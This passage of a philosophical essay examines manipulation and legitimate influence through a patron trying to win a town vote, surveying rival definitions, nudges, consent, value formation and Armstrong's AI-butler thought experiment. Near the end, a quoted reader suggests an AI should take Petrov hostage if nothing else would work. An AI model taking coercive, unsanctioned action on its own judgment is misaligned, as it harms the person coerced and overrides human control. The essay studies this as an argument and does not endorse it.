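The stronger oath also requires somebody to judge which choices are autonomous, and people have used such judgements to override others. Mill was wary of this. He condemned Mormon polygamy as a form of slavery for women, but he opposed stopping it by force because the women entered these marriages voluntarily. Enoch considers this a rare and disturbing failure, because Mill didn't ask what had shaped the women's choice. But Enoch concludes, in an argument he calls "dangerous", that where injustice has shaped a choice, the usual autonomy-based reason against interfering grows weaker and may disappear. If the town voted to keep the common, the patron could use this conclusion to argue that generations of hardship had left people afraid of change and that their vote was not really theirs.

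The feminist philosopher Uma Narayan described the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live largely in seclusion and wear veils in public. The women know that seclusion limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and social standing that go with it. Narayan refused to treat them as dupes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she proposed that a choice is autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion.

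By that standard, though, all five of the patron's methods leave the voters fully autonomous. A standard low enough to protect people from being overruled doesn't restrain an influencer, and raising it enough to restrain him would let others overrule nearly everyone. Using a low standard to decide who may choose, and a high one to judge what an influencer may do to them, avoids both problems.

Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, supports such a division. Competent people often make choices that fall short of autonomy, for instance through carelessness or self-deception. Barilan thinks that forcibly suppressing those choices would offend against people's dignity, even if not against their autonomy. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, favours a demanding account on which autonomy involves being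 able to recognise and respond to reasons. Knutzen still finds it plausible that competent adults are entitled to a strong presumption against paternalism, though a presumption is weaker than an absolute bar.

Enoch also qualifies the dangerous conclusion. He argues that a preference's lack of autonomy is never in itself a reason to interfere. Interventions often fail or do harm, and it is very hard for an outsider to know whether a woman has adapted her preferences or is sensibly choosing the best of several bad options. If she is choosing sensibly, taking away her best option without improving the others harms and insults her.

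So if the patron judges that a vote was not fully the town's own, he may use that judgement only to restrict himself. If he closed the mill to change the result, he should not act on the result, but he gains no authority to put his own decision in its place. English contract law has a similar rule. A court can set aside a contract obtained by undue influence if the influenced party asks, but the influencer can't use his own misconduct to escape a bargain he regrets. This leaves the decision to the weaker party, but it doesn't help people who have adapted so completely that they never ask.

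### The power that protection requires

Raz concluded from his three conditions that, besides not coercing or manipulating people, we must help them develop the abilities that autonomy requires and help create an adequate range of options. For most people this duty is modest and shared with others, for instance through taxes, but for a very capable agent it could become a mandate to run everything.

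If the patron swore to secure the conditions of autonomous choice, he would need to take an interest in the schools, since children acquire their judgement there. He would have to decide how many jobs, and how many kinds of job, were enough, and see that they existed. To protect the voters' independence, he would have to watch for and act against manipulation by anyone else, including rival buyers, newspapers and preachers. He would end up controlling what people learn, what they can choose between and who else may influence them. These are much the same powers he would use to get the land, and he would now have a duty to hold them.

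The duty is also very wide. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, argue that Raz's requirement of adequate options justifies environmental conservation in general. Wall argues that what counts as an adequate range depends on each person's goals and past commitments, so a protector couldn't give everyone the same options and would need to know a great deal about everyone's life. People's needs would also conflict. The shepherd needs the common to stay as it is, while a young couple may need houses on it. Wall doubts that any modern society can give all its members an adequate range, and if none can, the protector would have to choose between them.

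A defender of the duty could answer that someone will shape the schools and the job market anyway, so it should be someone who cares about autonomy. This is a fair point about governments, which can hardly avoid running schools and which voters can dismiss, but it is a poor argument for giving the work to the patron, because voters can't dismiss him.

A duty not to damage the conditions of choice is much safer than a duty to promote them. It forbids the patron some acts and permits no new ones, and in many cases he can comply by doing nothing. It also fits the ordinary view, which Barilan ascribes to most ethical doctrines, that the duty not to interfere is much stronger than the duty to help. If the patron put promotion first, he could justify slanting the news for a hundred voters to improve the judgement of a thousand, much as he could justify swapping one ballot to prevent three others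 from being swapped.

But an agent who only avoids doing damage could walk past the man in the pit, since he didn't dig it and the man's options were already few. Surely he ought to help, and the kind of help matters a great deal. He could throw down a rope, and the man would climb out and need nothing more from him. Or he could come every day with better food, books and a choice of games, which would steadily increase the man's options but leave him dependent on his visitor for all of them.

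The patron can run the town's school himself and choose the teachers, or he can give the town's elected school board a single large endowment that he can't take back. The endowment would improve the voters' judgement and also reduce his influence over them. So a reasonable version of the stronger oath would forbid him to damage the conditions of choice, whatever good he expected from it, and would ask him to promote them only in ways that leave people less dependent on him. Even an unconditional gift creates gratitude, which may win him some votes, but it gives him much less influence than running the school would.

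The duty not to do damage is hard to apply when the agent is very large. The patron employs half the town, so almost anything he does with the mill narrows somebody's options. New looms put the older weavers out of work, but keeping the old looms may lose customers. A ban on all damage would leave him unable to run a business, and a ban on serious damage requires someone else to decide what is serious. Damage must also be measured against some baseline. If he built the mill, he could say that closing it only returns the town to its state before he came. He could keep the oath more easily if he owned less, and he could start by selling the mill to several buyers who have no interest in the common.

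## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence

The stronger oath rules out manipulation, so the patron can't keep it until he knows what manipulation is. If he promised not to influence the voters at all, he couldn't even speak at a public meeting, but his original oath allowed almost everything he had planned. He needs a line between the two that he can apply to himself before he acts.

Telling people only selected truths is a hard case for any line between manipulation and legitimate influence. Suppose the patron hires ten surveyors, who work independently and each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about whether the common will flood too often to be worth keeping. Three predict flooding and seven don't, which is the expected split if the land is sound. He sends every household a leaflet with his name on it that accurately reports the three surveys that predict flooding and leaves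 out the other seven. As before, the voters initially put the chance of flooding at 0.3 and would sell if it reached 0.5.

A voter who takes the leaflet at face value multiplies her odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3, for each survey. Her odds rise from 3 to 7 to 49 to 9, a probability of 84 per cent, and she votes to sell. If she had seen all ten surveys, she would have put the chance at about 1.4 per cent. The leaflet contains no false statement, and her arithmetic is correct. A warier voter would wonder what the leaflet left out, but participants in the persuasion experiments mostly failed to discount what they heard for such omissions.

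### Rival definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. Having failed to persuade her with reasons, he could make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to find a definition that covers them and excludes legitimate influence.

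One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits the subliminal advertisement of popular legend, which makes people in a cinema buy popcorn without thinking about it. (The best-known report of such an advertisement was apparently a hoax, as Aylsworth points out in *Autonomy and Manipulation*.) But Tonya is thinking the whole time, so on a strict reading none of Irving's tactics would count as manipulation. On a looser reading, any influence other than rational argument would count, including a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs or a good suit worn to a job interview.

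Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says it has a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate, and few of them would notice why. However, a teenager who nags her father for a new phone isn't manipulating him by this definition, because she hides neither the nagging nor its purpose.

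In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compared manipulating someone to operating three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires fit what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal. Noggle's model case is Iago, who uses hints, leading questions and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. This trickery account is harder to apply to teenagers who tell a friend they will drop him unless he smokes, because they may mean it and he may be right to worry.

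In a 2025 book, Noggle tried to cover pressure as well. His *Mistake Account* defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or a choice against one's own better judgement. If a worn-out father buys the phone while still thinking he shouldn't, his daughter has manipulated him. But if he calmly decides that a quiet house is worth the price, he has made no obvious mistake, even though she nagged him just as hard.

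Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, explained manipulation in terms of pressure and placed it between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. This account doesn't cover Iago, who puts no such pressure on Othello. But most people who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

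Michael Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's careless attitude. On this definition, a manipulator influences someone without regard to whether his method shows her any reason to do what he wants. This fits a case in Sunstein's *Manipulation* well, in which a social media platform uses AI to learn which videos each user will click on and builds a personal feed to keep people watching. Its owners may not want to mislead anyone. But Klenk's definition also seems to cover a man who wears a good suit to an interview without asking whether the suit is a reason to hire him.

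Massimo Renzo holds that manipulating someone means intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to respond to them properly. She may do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. His account explains why frightening someone into a choice that is good for her can still be manipulation. It fits less well with Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend that. Whether manipulation requires intending the effect is a large question in its own right.

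Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher at Ben-Gurion University, thinks all these searches for a definition fail for the same reason. Cohen's *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, one we apply using a set of criteria, none of which is necessary. The criteria all relate to treating a person as a mechanism. They include exploiting psychological weaknesses, concealing the influence, having unwanted effects, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. An influence can meet more or fewer of them, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and legitimate influence. This explains why sensible people disagree about surgeons who choose their words with care. It also means that putting a nervous guest at ease with a little flattery counts as manipulation, which is not how most people use the word.

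The accounts give different verdicts on the patron's leaflet:

| Account | Is the leaflet manipulative? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | The voters think about the surveys and draw a conclusion |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless voters could easily learn about the other seven surveys | They can see the leaflet but not the selection |
| Trickery | Yes, if he thinks the missing surveys matter | He deliberately leaves out relevant facts |
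| Mistake | Yes | It works by making voters far too sure of flooding |
| Pressure | No | Voting against him costs nothing |
| Klenk | Yes | He chose the surveys for their effect |
| Renzo | Yes | He wants the voters to misjudge their reasons |
| Shlomo Cohen | To some degree | He conceals something, but people expect a buyer to argue his own side |

Under most of the accounts, the leaflet is manipulative, but under some the patron is innocent if he has convinced himself that the seven surveyors were incompetent. In Noggle's 1996 version of the trickery account, for example, an influencer manipulates only if he departs from what he himself considers ideal. Other defenders of that account, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, so the patron's sincerity is irrelevant. Someone choosing a rule for a powerful agent should probably prefer the objective standard, because the patron has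 a strong motive to deceive himself.

The patron could also have kept all ten surveys secret and sent out no leaflet. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, discusses a similar case, in which someone withholds information from a woman for her own good. She thinks just as she would have otherwise, but Cholbi argues that the other person is still trying to regulate her thinking, since he has worked out what she would do if she knew. The same seems true of the patron, whatever his motive. Yet we don't usually expect a buyer to tell a seller everything he knows. When manipulation is wrong, Patricia Greenspan (2003) thinks, it is because it sets unfair terms of exchange, with one party taking more than a fair share of power over the other's choice. A stranger bidding at an auction can fairly keep his survey to himself, but a man who employs half the town and chairs its council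 probably can't.

### Nudges and unavoidable influence

Thaler and Sunstein's nudges also raise the question of manipulation, even when the aim is kind. Defenders of nudges often say that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so defenders see nothing wrong with putting the fruit there.

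The Stanford article replies with an example. Jones and a rival are on a crowded underground train, on their way to a job interview. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, and Jones uses this as cover to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse him for aiming it at his rival. Similarly, even if every presentation pushes people one way or the other, nobody is thereby entitled to choose the direction.

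If the patron prints the ballot paper, either "keep" or "sell" must come first. Field trials suggest that the order would have a small effect, but it might be enough to decide a close vote. The patron can avoid choosing the order by tossing a coin or asking the clerk to decide. More generally, someone who can't avoid influencing a decision can often avoid choosing which way to influence it.

This reply works better against the patron, who stands to gain from the result, than against the cafeteria manager, who wants people to eat what most of them would say they want to eat. Philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, and some think a nudge can be manipulative and still justified.

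### Changing the situation instead of the person

Joel Rudinow described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself, and the officer brings him in and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. By tricking the officer, the man gets the psychiatrist to do what he wants without doing anything to her mind.

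The political scientist William Riker called tactics like the one that trapped the psychiatrist *heresthetic*, which he explained as "structuring the world so you can win". His examples include redrawing electoral districts. Claudia Mills, who defined manipulation as passing off bad reasons as good ones, preferred to keep the word for influence on what goes on inside a person. In his 1996 paper, Noggle also excluded cases like Rudinow's, and compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse.

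If Mills and Noggle are right about what "manipulation" means, a promise not to manipulate doesn't cover three of the patron's five methods, because setting the order of the motions, closing the mill and bringing in new voters all change the situation. The three voters who lose the common to the chairman make no mistakes and see every motion coming. Even the pressure account doesn't clearly cover the mill, because it stays shut however people vote. So the patron could accept the best possible definition of manipulation and still steer the town towards a sale. Only the other parts of the stronger oath could rule this out.

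The boundary isn't sharp, though. Iago only moves a handkerchief, which changes Othello's surroundings, but this works by creating a false belief. The sports ground also changes the surroundings, and it works by creating a taste for football.

### Whether autonomy is the reason not to manipulate

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that when we have a duty not to manipulate or deceive one another, it has little to do with the value of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she gives two reasons. First, a manipulator normally relies on the other person to make a choice, so he doesn't take away her ability to choose. Second, an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, since it is everywhere in human life and often does people good. Buss's main example is romantic love, which usually involves, and may require, some charm, concealment and calculated delay.

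The first part is right about formal rights, since the leaflet leaves every voter with her vote. But autonomy depends on more than formal rights. If a voter wants to keep the common if it is dry, and votes to sell it because of the leaflet, she still has her values and her ability to reason. She has nonetheless acted against what she cares about, and a defender of autonomy can fairly call that a loss of autonomy.

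Buss's point about love is harder to answer, because many people are glad that somebody took the trouble to charm them. One reply is that autonomous people accept only some kinds of manipulation, and those kinds are not wrong, just as footballers consent to tackles on the pitch but not in the street. Another is that seduction isn't as innocent as Buss suggests. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues, partly from autonomy, that some seduction is always presumptively immoral even though it involves no force or fraud and nobody in desperate need. Both replies depend on distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable manipulation, so they don't support a ban on all of it.

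Shlomo Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further than Buss. He looks for a feature that could make all manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, and finds none that is always present. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when reasoning with them would be useless or make things worse. De Marco and Davies's *Manipulation* introduces two journal issues on this continuing debate, which set Cohen's view against Noggle's and include comments by four other philosophers.

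Suppose Tonya decides, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner. Weeks later she is tempted to go back, and Irving keeps her away by playing on her fears. He seems to have supported her autonomy, since she carries out her own decision. If manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy, he has done nothing wrong. But most people would say that an honest way of helping her would have been better.

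A defender of autonomy could deny that there was anything to regret. Or she could say that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy that evening but increased it over her life, which explains why he should have looked for another way and why he was justified when there wasn't one. The second answer is attractive, but it treats autonomy as a goal, so someone who regards respect for autonomy as a side constraint can't give it. A patron with enough foresight could also use it to excuse a great deal.

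Renzo explains the regret differently. When Irving manipulates Tonya, he uses her capacity to reason as an instrument of his plan. He may have made her happiness his aim, but he doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This Kantian complaint doesn't depend on whether she ends up with more or less autonomy. Shlomo Cohen's *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) rejects the claim that manipulation always shows disrespect, but Renzo's point seems right about Irving, unless Tonya had asked him in advance to do whatever it took.

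Another reason against manipulation doesn't depend on respect. *Evaluating Manipulation (2025)* argues that manipulators replace people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who usually know less about those lives. This is a good reason for most of us not to manipulate, but like any reason that rests on an agent's fallibility, it is weak against the patron.

None of these arguments justifies an absolute rule against manipulation. If Tonya had hidden a bomb in a city, hardly anyone would object to an interrogator who tricked her into revealing its location. An absolute rule becomes worse as the definition of manipulation becomes broader. Someone who defined manipulation as everything between argument and coercion, and then banned it, would be left with argument alone. So if the patron wants a side constraint, he should choose a narrow one that he can keep, such as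 never trying to win a vote by creating a belief he thinks is false or unsupported. He could treat other manipulation as something he needs a good reason to do.

### Openness

Since the definitions disagree, an agent might instead ask whether his influence would still work if he told people exactly what he was doing and why. Alan Strudler similarly described manipulation as changing what someone does through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it.

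The leaflet fails the test because the voters would keep the land if the patron added the sentence "I paid for ten surveys, and the other seven found no risk". The result also depends on what he discloses. If he told them only that he wanted to buy the land, which they already knew, he might lose very few votes. An honest test therefore requires him to reveal why he chose this way of influencing them over the others.

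Many objectionable influences, such as nagging, pass the test because they work in the open. Greenspan describes a colleague who always asks for your agreement just before you have to teach, while visibly very agitated. You eventually see what he is doing, but his agitation still rattles you, and Greenspan thinks he has violated your autonomy even if you manage to refuse. Disclosure didn't weaken the influence of the chatbot that promoted index funds, and it wouldn't weaken the patron's control of the agenda either.

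Some influences seem harmless even though they fail the test of whether they would still work if disclosed. You might cheer up a friend by steering the conversation towards the good things in his life, and it would stop working if you announced it. Greenspan also mentions a teacher who hides her doubts about her subject from beginners to get them interested in it. Failing the test is a strong warning when the influencer stands to gain, but passing it is only weak evidence that the influence is legitimate.

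### Endorsement

The patron could instead ask whether the person would approve of both the aim and the method of the influence. Greenspan considers the suggestion that manipulation is justified only if the person would. Aylsworth defends a version of this condition for advertising, based on Christman's test of how a desire came about.

Aylsworth compares two users of social media. Maya's sites detect her unconscious fears and show her news and advertisements that play on them, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read a wider range of opinions, but he keeps going back to the same few partisan outlets. The site has detected his unconscious desire for sex appeal, so it shows him advertisements suggesting that well-read people are attractive. He starts to read more widely and thinks he simply enjoys it. Both sites bypass their users' reasoning.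 Maya would be angry to learn how, but Ricardo might not be. Aylsworth admits, though, that Ricardo might dislike the method even while welcoming the result.

The test also gives a sensible answer about Samantha, who goes to a hypnotist to stop smoking and doesn't mind how he does it. It explains why Irving's position would improve if Tonya had asked him for help. But influence can be justified without passing the test. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about control over the values of people and machines, imagines a Nazi about to kill five children. The only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart containing a drug that will make him permanently kind. He would never approve, even on reflection, and Carlsmith thinks that one may still shoot. Carlsmith would judge very differently if the target were a harmless woman who likes collecting paperclips. The dart is justified because the man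 is about to commit murder, and bad or unusual values alone would not be enough.

A harder problem is when to ask. Asking afterwards has the same problem as Frankfurt's test, since the influencer may have shaped the approval too. Critics of advertising such as Richard Lippke say that it sells a whole consumer way of life along with the products, so it is no surprise that people who want the products approve of wanting them. Almost every adult who grew up playing on the patron's sports ground would say that she was glad of it. If approval afterwards were enough, reshaping someone's desires would fail the test only when it had not fully worked.

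Asking for consent beforehand avoids this, but it would rule out too much. A man who grew up with a strong prejudice might refuse in advance to let anyone talk him out of it, yet someone who persuades him anyway with good arguments has done him no wrong. Vague advance consent is also easy to exploit. Greenspan mentions Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the Sirens' song. If the crew then mutinied, they would be using his consent for something he never agreed to.

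For adults, a reasonable rule would combine the two. The patron should get a person's approval before using any influence that works around her judgement. The approval should cover both the method and the purpose, and she should have the chance to withdraw it while she still can. Argument doesn't need such approval, because it gives her something she can reject. As with any request for consent, this rule restrains the patron only if he doesn't also control how the question is put to her.

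### Forming the values of the young

Adults have to influence small children, who can't approve of the influence beforehand because they don't yet have settled values to judge it by. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and critic C. S. Lewis tried to explain what makes some of this influence legitimate.

Lewis believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao, and he thought that cultures all over the world had recognised it. A Roman father who believes that it is good to die for one's country, and teaches his son so, passes on a standard that he himself obeys. Lewis called this initiating, and compared it to "old birds teaching young birds to fly". A father who doesn't believe it, but finds it useful for his son to believe it, is conditioning the boy, as a poultry-keeper shapes young birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis feared that a future generation would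 learn to produce whatever conscience it liked in its descendants, and that a few hundred "conditioners" would then rule everyone who came after.

Lewis's contrast lets us judge the sports ground more clearly than any of the definitions does. The patron wants the children to prefer football to blackberries so that they will sell him the land, not because he thinks football is better, and they don't know his purpose. In Lewis's terms he is a poultry-keeper, however good the pitch is. A teacher of theirs who loves football and starts a team has the same effect on the children but has done nothing wrong.

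Carlsmith doubts that Lewis's contrast is enough to tell manipulation from legitimate influence. If there is no objective morality, any lesson the Roman father chooses comes from his own preferences, and by Lewis's reasoning every parent counts as a poultry-keeper. Carlsmith thinks this conclusion is plainly too strong, because it would condemn parents, friends and artists along with tyrants. Believing in an objective morality doesn't settle the matter either, since people who had found the true values could still do wrong by forcing them into everyone else's brains.

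A parent who tries to influence a small child only in ways she would endorse from her own point of view may find no answer to what she would endorse, because she is partly like clay, with no fixed self to consult. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wants to teach sharing and then wonders whether the child is, at heart, a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who despised self-sacrifice. Adults are still partly like clay, which is why friends, books and love affairs can change what they want most. Refusing to shape children isn't neutral, because chance or the patron will shape them instead.

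Carlsmith also distinguishes creating a person who will love beauty from altering an existing person who doesn't want to change, a distinction Lewis misses. The new person isn't a slave merely because somebody foresaw his choices, since he still makes them and nobody threatens him or holds him back. This seems right about creating people, but it doesn't settle the case of the town's children, who already exist and whose tastes are still forming.

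Carlsmith lists some things that matter when influencing people who already exist, even if there is no objective morality: whether they consent, whether they understand what they are getting into, whether they are free to stay out, and how the influence reaches them. Presenting someone with thought experiments is different from adjusting the connections in her brain, although both causally affect her brain. He adds that current AI training methods are closer to adjusting the connections, which would matter morally if AI systems can be wronged.

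Children meet few of these conditions at first but can meet more as they grow, so one could apply the test of openness later. When the girl is eighteen, her mother can say, "I taught you to share because I think people should", and the girl can argue with that or give it up. Her mother also applied the same standard to herself and was only one of many influences on the girl. The patron would have to say, "I built the ground so that you would vote to sell." That ought to make the girl reconsider selling the common, so he has a reason not to tell her.

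Even this postponed test depends on how thorough he has been. The girl may hear the whole story, walk over to the common, see nothing there that interests her, and vote to sell. She has a full explanation and a free choice, and she still does what he planned when she was six. Nobody can find out what she would have chosen if she had grown up without his influence.

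## Foreseen, intended and accidental influence

If the patron had never built the sports ground, the girl would have grown up beside an empty field, and that would have shaped her too. Everything people do affects what others decide, mostly in ways nobody notices. If a baker starts opening an hour earlier, two neighbours might meet in her queue and talk about the common, and one of them might change her vote. Keeping her old hours would also have affected the vote, because the neighbours would have talked to other people or to nobody.

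Nobody would accuse the baker of steering the vote. She couldn't have known how her new hours would affect it, so the effect didn't depend on what she wanted. The patron, however, can foresee such effects. Suppose the mill's summer holiday has to fall in one of the first two weeks of June, and the town votes at the end of the month on whether to sell the common. In the first week the common is full of flowers, and he foresees that enough families will picnic there to save it. By the second week it will be mown and bare, and the town will vote to sell. The town will also vote to sell if he cancels the holiday, because people will be at work instead. He can't keep out of the decision by doing nothing, because he knows what that will lead to. The more an agent foresees, the more of its ordinary choices become choices about what other people will decide.

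### Knowing the effect without choosing by it

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, discusses this problem in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, an essay based on an idea he developed with Rebecca Gorman. His example is Stanislav Petrov, who was monitoring the Soviet early-warning system on 26 September 1983 when its satellites reported five incoming nuclear missiles. Passing the report to higher command could easily have started a nuclear war, because Soviet policy was to launch on warning of an attack. Petrov disobeyed orders and did not pass it on. Armstrong asks whether Petrov had free will, and then varies the story.

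Suppose the incident is still going on and Petrov hasn't made up his mind, or it is over but we haven't heard what he did. These versions differ from the real one only in timing or in what we know, and Petrov's freedom shouldn't depend on what somebody else knows. Now suppose we learn that he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. This is more unsettling, though we have only learned more about the causes of his decision. Next, suppose somebody gave him the porridge to settle what he would decide. Finally, suppose a man with a gun forced him to keep quiet.

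Armstrong says that choosing Petrov's porridge in order to influence him is manipulation, and that threatening him with a gun is coercion. He thinks the gunman leaves Petrov as much free will as before in the philosophical sense, since Petrov can still choose to send the report and die. So whatever is wrong with the threat must depend on Petrov's surroundings as well as his mind. The porridge case is harder to explain, because someone has to decide what Petrov eats, and it isn't obvious why that person's purpose should matter.

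Armstrong then imagines an AI butler that must either serve Petrov breakfast or let him go hungry, and hunger would affect his decision too. A butler that doesn't know how eggs affect his decision isn't manipulating him by serving them. Armstrong thinks that learning this can't by itself make serving the same breakfast manipulative, and that it would be foolish to restrain the butler by keeping it ignorant. He concludes that the butler should know how its acts affect people's decisions but ignore that influence when choosing how to act. He leaves open exactly how to define this indifference, and the definition depends partly on what one compares the agent's influence with.

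The sale is worth 10 to the patron. Suppose closing the mill in the first week of June would cost him 2 in lost orders, and closing it in the second week would cost 1. If he follows Armstrong's rule, he leaves out the 10 and picks the second week because it is cheaper, and he gets the land. If the costs were reversed, he would pick the first week and not get the land. A patron who took the vote into account would pick the second week in both cases.

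Nobody could tell from a single holiday which of these two patrons was which, but the town might be able to after many decisions. If the patron's other reasons have nothing to do with the common, they should favour the sale about half the time, and they would favour it ten times in a row with a probability of about one in a thousand. But the town would have to know which choices favoured the sale, and the patron can foresee that much better than the town can.

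The rule also leaves him to decide which other reasons count. The lost orders are a reason to choose the second week, but the mill hands may prefer the first, and a man who wants the land will tend to conclude that the orders matter more. He could guard against this by settling his reasons before he works out the effect on the vote, or by letting the hands pick the week. A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested another safeguard. The butler could tell Petrov what it knows about breakfast, so that Petrov could resist the effect if he didn't endorse it. The reader admitted that a much more intelligent agent might not be able to explain everything it knew.

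### Whether foreseeing is better than intending

Armstrong's rule depends on the difference between aiming at an effect and only foreseeing it. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, makes the same distinction. It holds that causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible even when causing it on purpose would be wrong. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it could shorten his life, but may not give it in order to kill him.

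Jones, who used the crush on an underground train to bump a rival out of the door, intended the bump. If he had lost his balance and fallen against the man, it would have been an accident. In a third case, he steps back to let a woman with a pushchair get off, knowing that this will force his rival out. To find out whether he intends that, we can ask what he would do if the rival grabbed a rail and stayed on. He intends it if he would push again, but not if he would be satisfied that the woman got off. Even then, most people would think badly of him if he could have warned his rival and kept quiet because the result suited him.

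A reader of *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* supported this objection with an example. If you give a child something that looks like a water pistol but fires a chemical round, you are responsible for any deaths, although the child freely pulls the trigger. The law on negligent killing holds people responsible for some deaths they failed to anticipate. As they become able to foresee more, the reader argued, the same conduct moves towards manslaughter and then murder. So someone who believed that serving eggs would lead to a missile launch, and served them anyway, would be guilty even if he intended only to provide breakfast.

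This objection is right about the deaths, and Armstrong's rule can't be a complete guide to what a far-sighted agent should do. But it doesn't show that foresight makes the breakfast manipulative. The person who serves the eggs may wrong the people who die and still not manipulate Petrov. The objection is also much weaker when the only effect is on a decision that belongs to the people making it. We can say that deaths are bad without asking whose choice they were. To count a vote to sell as a harm, the patron would have to decide on the town's behalf how it ought to vote, which the rule tells him not to do.

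The hardest case for indifference is when the agent knows that leaving people alone will lead to disaster. Another reader imagined a Petrov who wants as many people as possible to die, and a clairvoyant who respects him but suspects that he is wrong about his own values. In the first version, the clairvoyant has an open-ended conversation with Petrov, using only the kinds of influence they have both accepted as fair, and persuades him not to send the report. In the second, Petrov won't listen to anyone, so the clairvoyant swaps his breakfast. In the third, the clairvoyant respects his choice, and Petrov starts a nuclear war.

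The clairvoyant in the third version is hard to admire. Another reader thought a well-behaved AI should certainly serve the porridge, and should take Petrov hostage if nothing else would work. Armstrong agreed that influence is clearly good when it saves the world, but said he was trying to capture the value that he and some other people place on a certain amount of non-manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the work of Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as a vice of seeking too much influence over others. The opposite vice is seeking too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home.

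A defender of autonomy can accept all this. Whether to start a nuclear war is not Petrov's private affair, and Mill's principle allows people to interfere with someone to prevent harm to others. The clairvoyant also tried an honest conversation before touching the breakfast, and the patron could try honesty first too. If he foresees that the common is about to collapse into old mine workings, he should publish his evidence, even though he knows the town will then sell and he will profit. He would be giving the voters a reason, and he would publish it just as readily if the land were his and the buyer were somebody else. But he has to be honest with himself about whether he really would, because expecting to profit from an emergency makes him a poor judge of whether there is one.

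### Whether an arranged choice is still one's own

Apart from what the patron may do, we can ask about the voter who goes on a picnic in the week he picked for her. If someone arranged her circumstances so that she would choose as she did, was the choice hers?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this as part of the debate about free will and determinism. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists think that people could act freely and be morally responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny it. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys a family of arguments for incompatibilism. Each starts from a manipulated person who seems not to be responsible for what he does, and the next premise is that he doesn't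 differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Derk Pereboom's version is a series of four stories about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In every story Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, approves of the desire he acts on, responds sensibly to reasons, and can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.

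1. A team of neuroscientists made Plum and controls him by a radio-like device, producing each of his mental states from moment to moment, including the reasoning that leads him to kill.
2. The neuroscientists made Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in a rather selfish way, but they can't control him afterwards. In the circumstances he meets, this programming causes him to kill.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being whose home and community trained him to be equally selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
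4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and turned out equally selfish.

Most people think the Plum with the radio device isn't responsible. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant changes from one story to the next. A delay between the programming and the murder shouldn't matter, and strict training differs from programming only in being less strange. He concludes that if the radio-controlled Plum isn't responsible, neither is the ordinary one, and so determinism rules out responsibility.

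Alfred Mele's *zygote argument* involves no interference with a living person, even early in life. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, wants an event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, so she works out which fertilised egg to create in a woman called Mary. The egg grows into Ernie, who thirty years later does the act that brings about the event. Many people still think that Ernie isn't responsible for the act.

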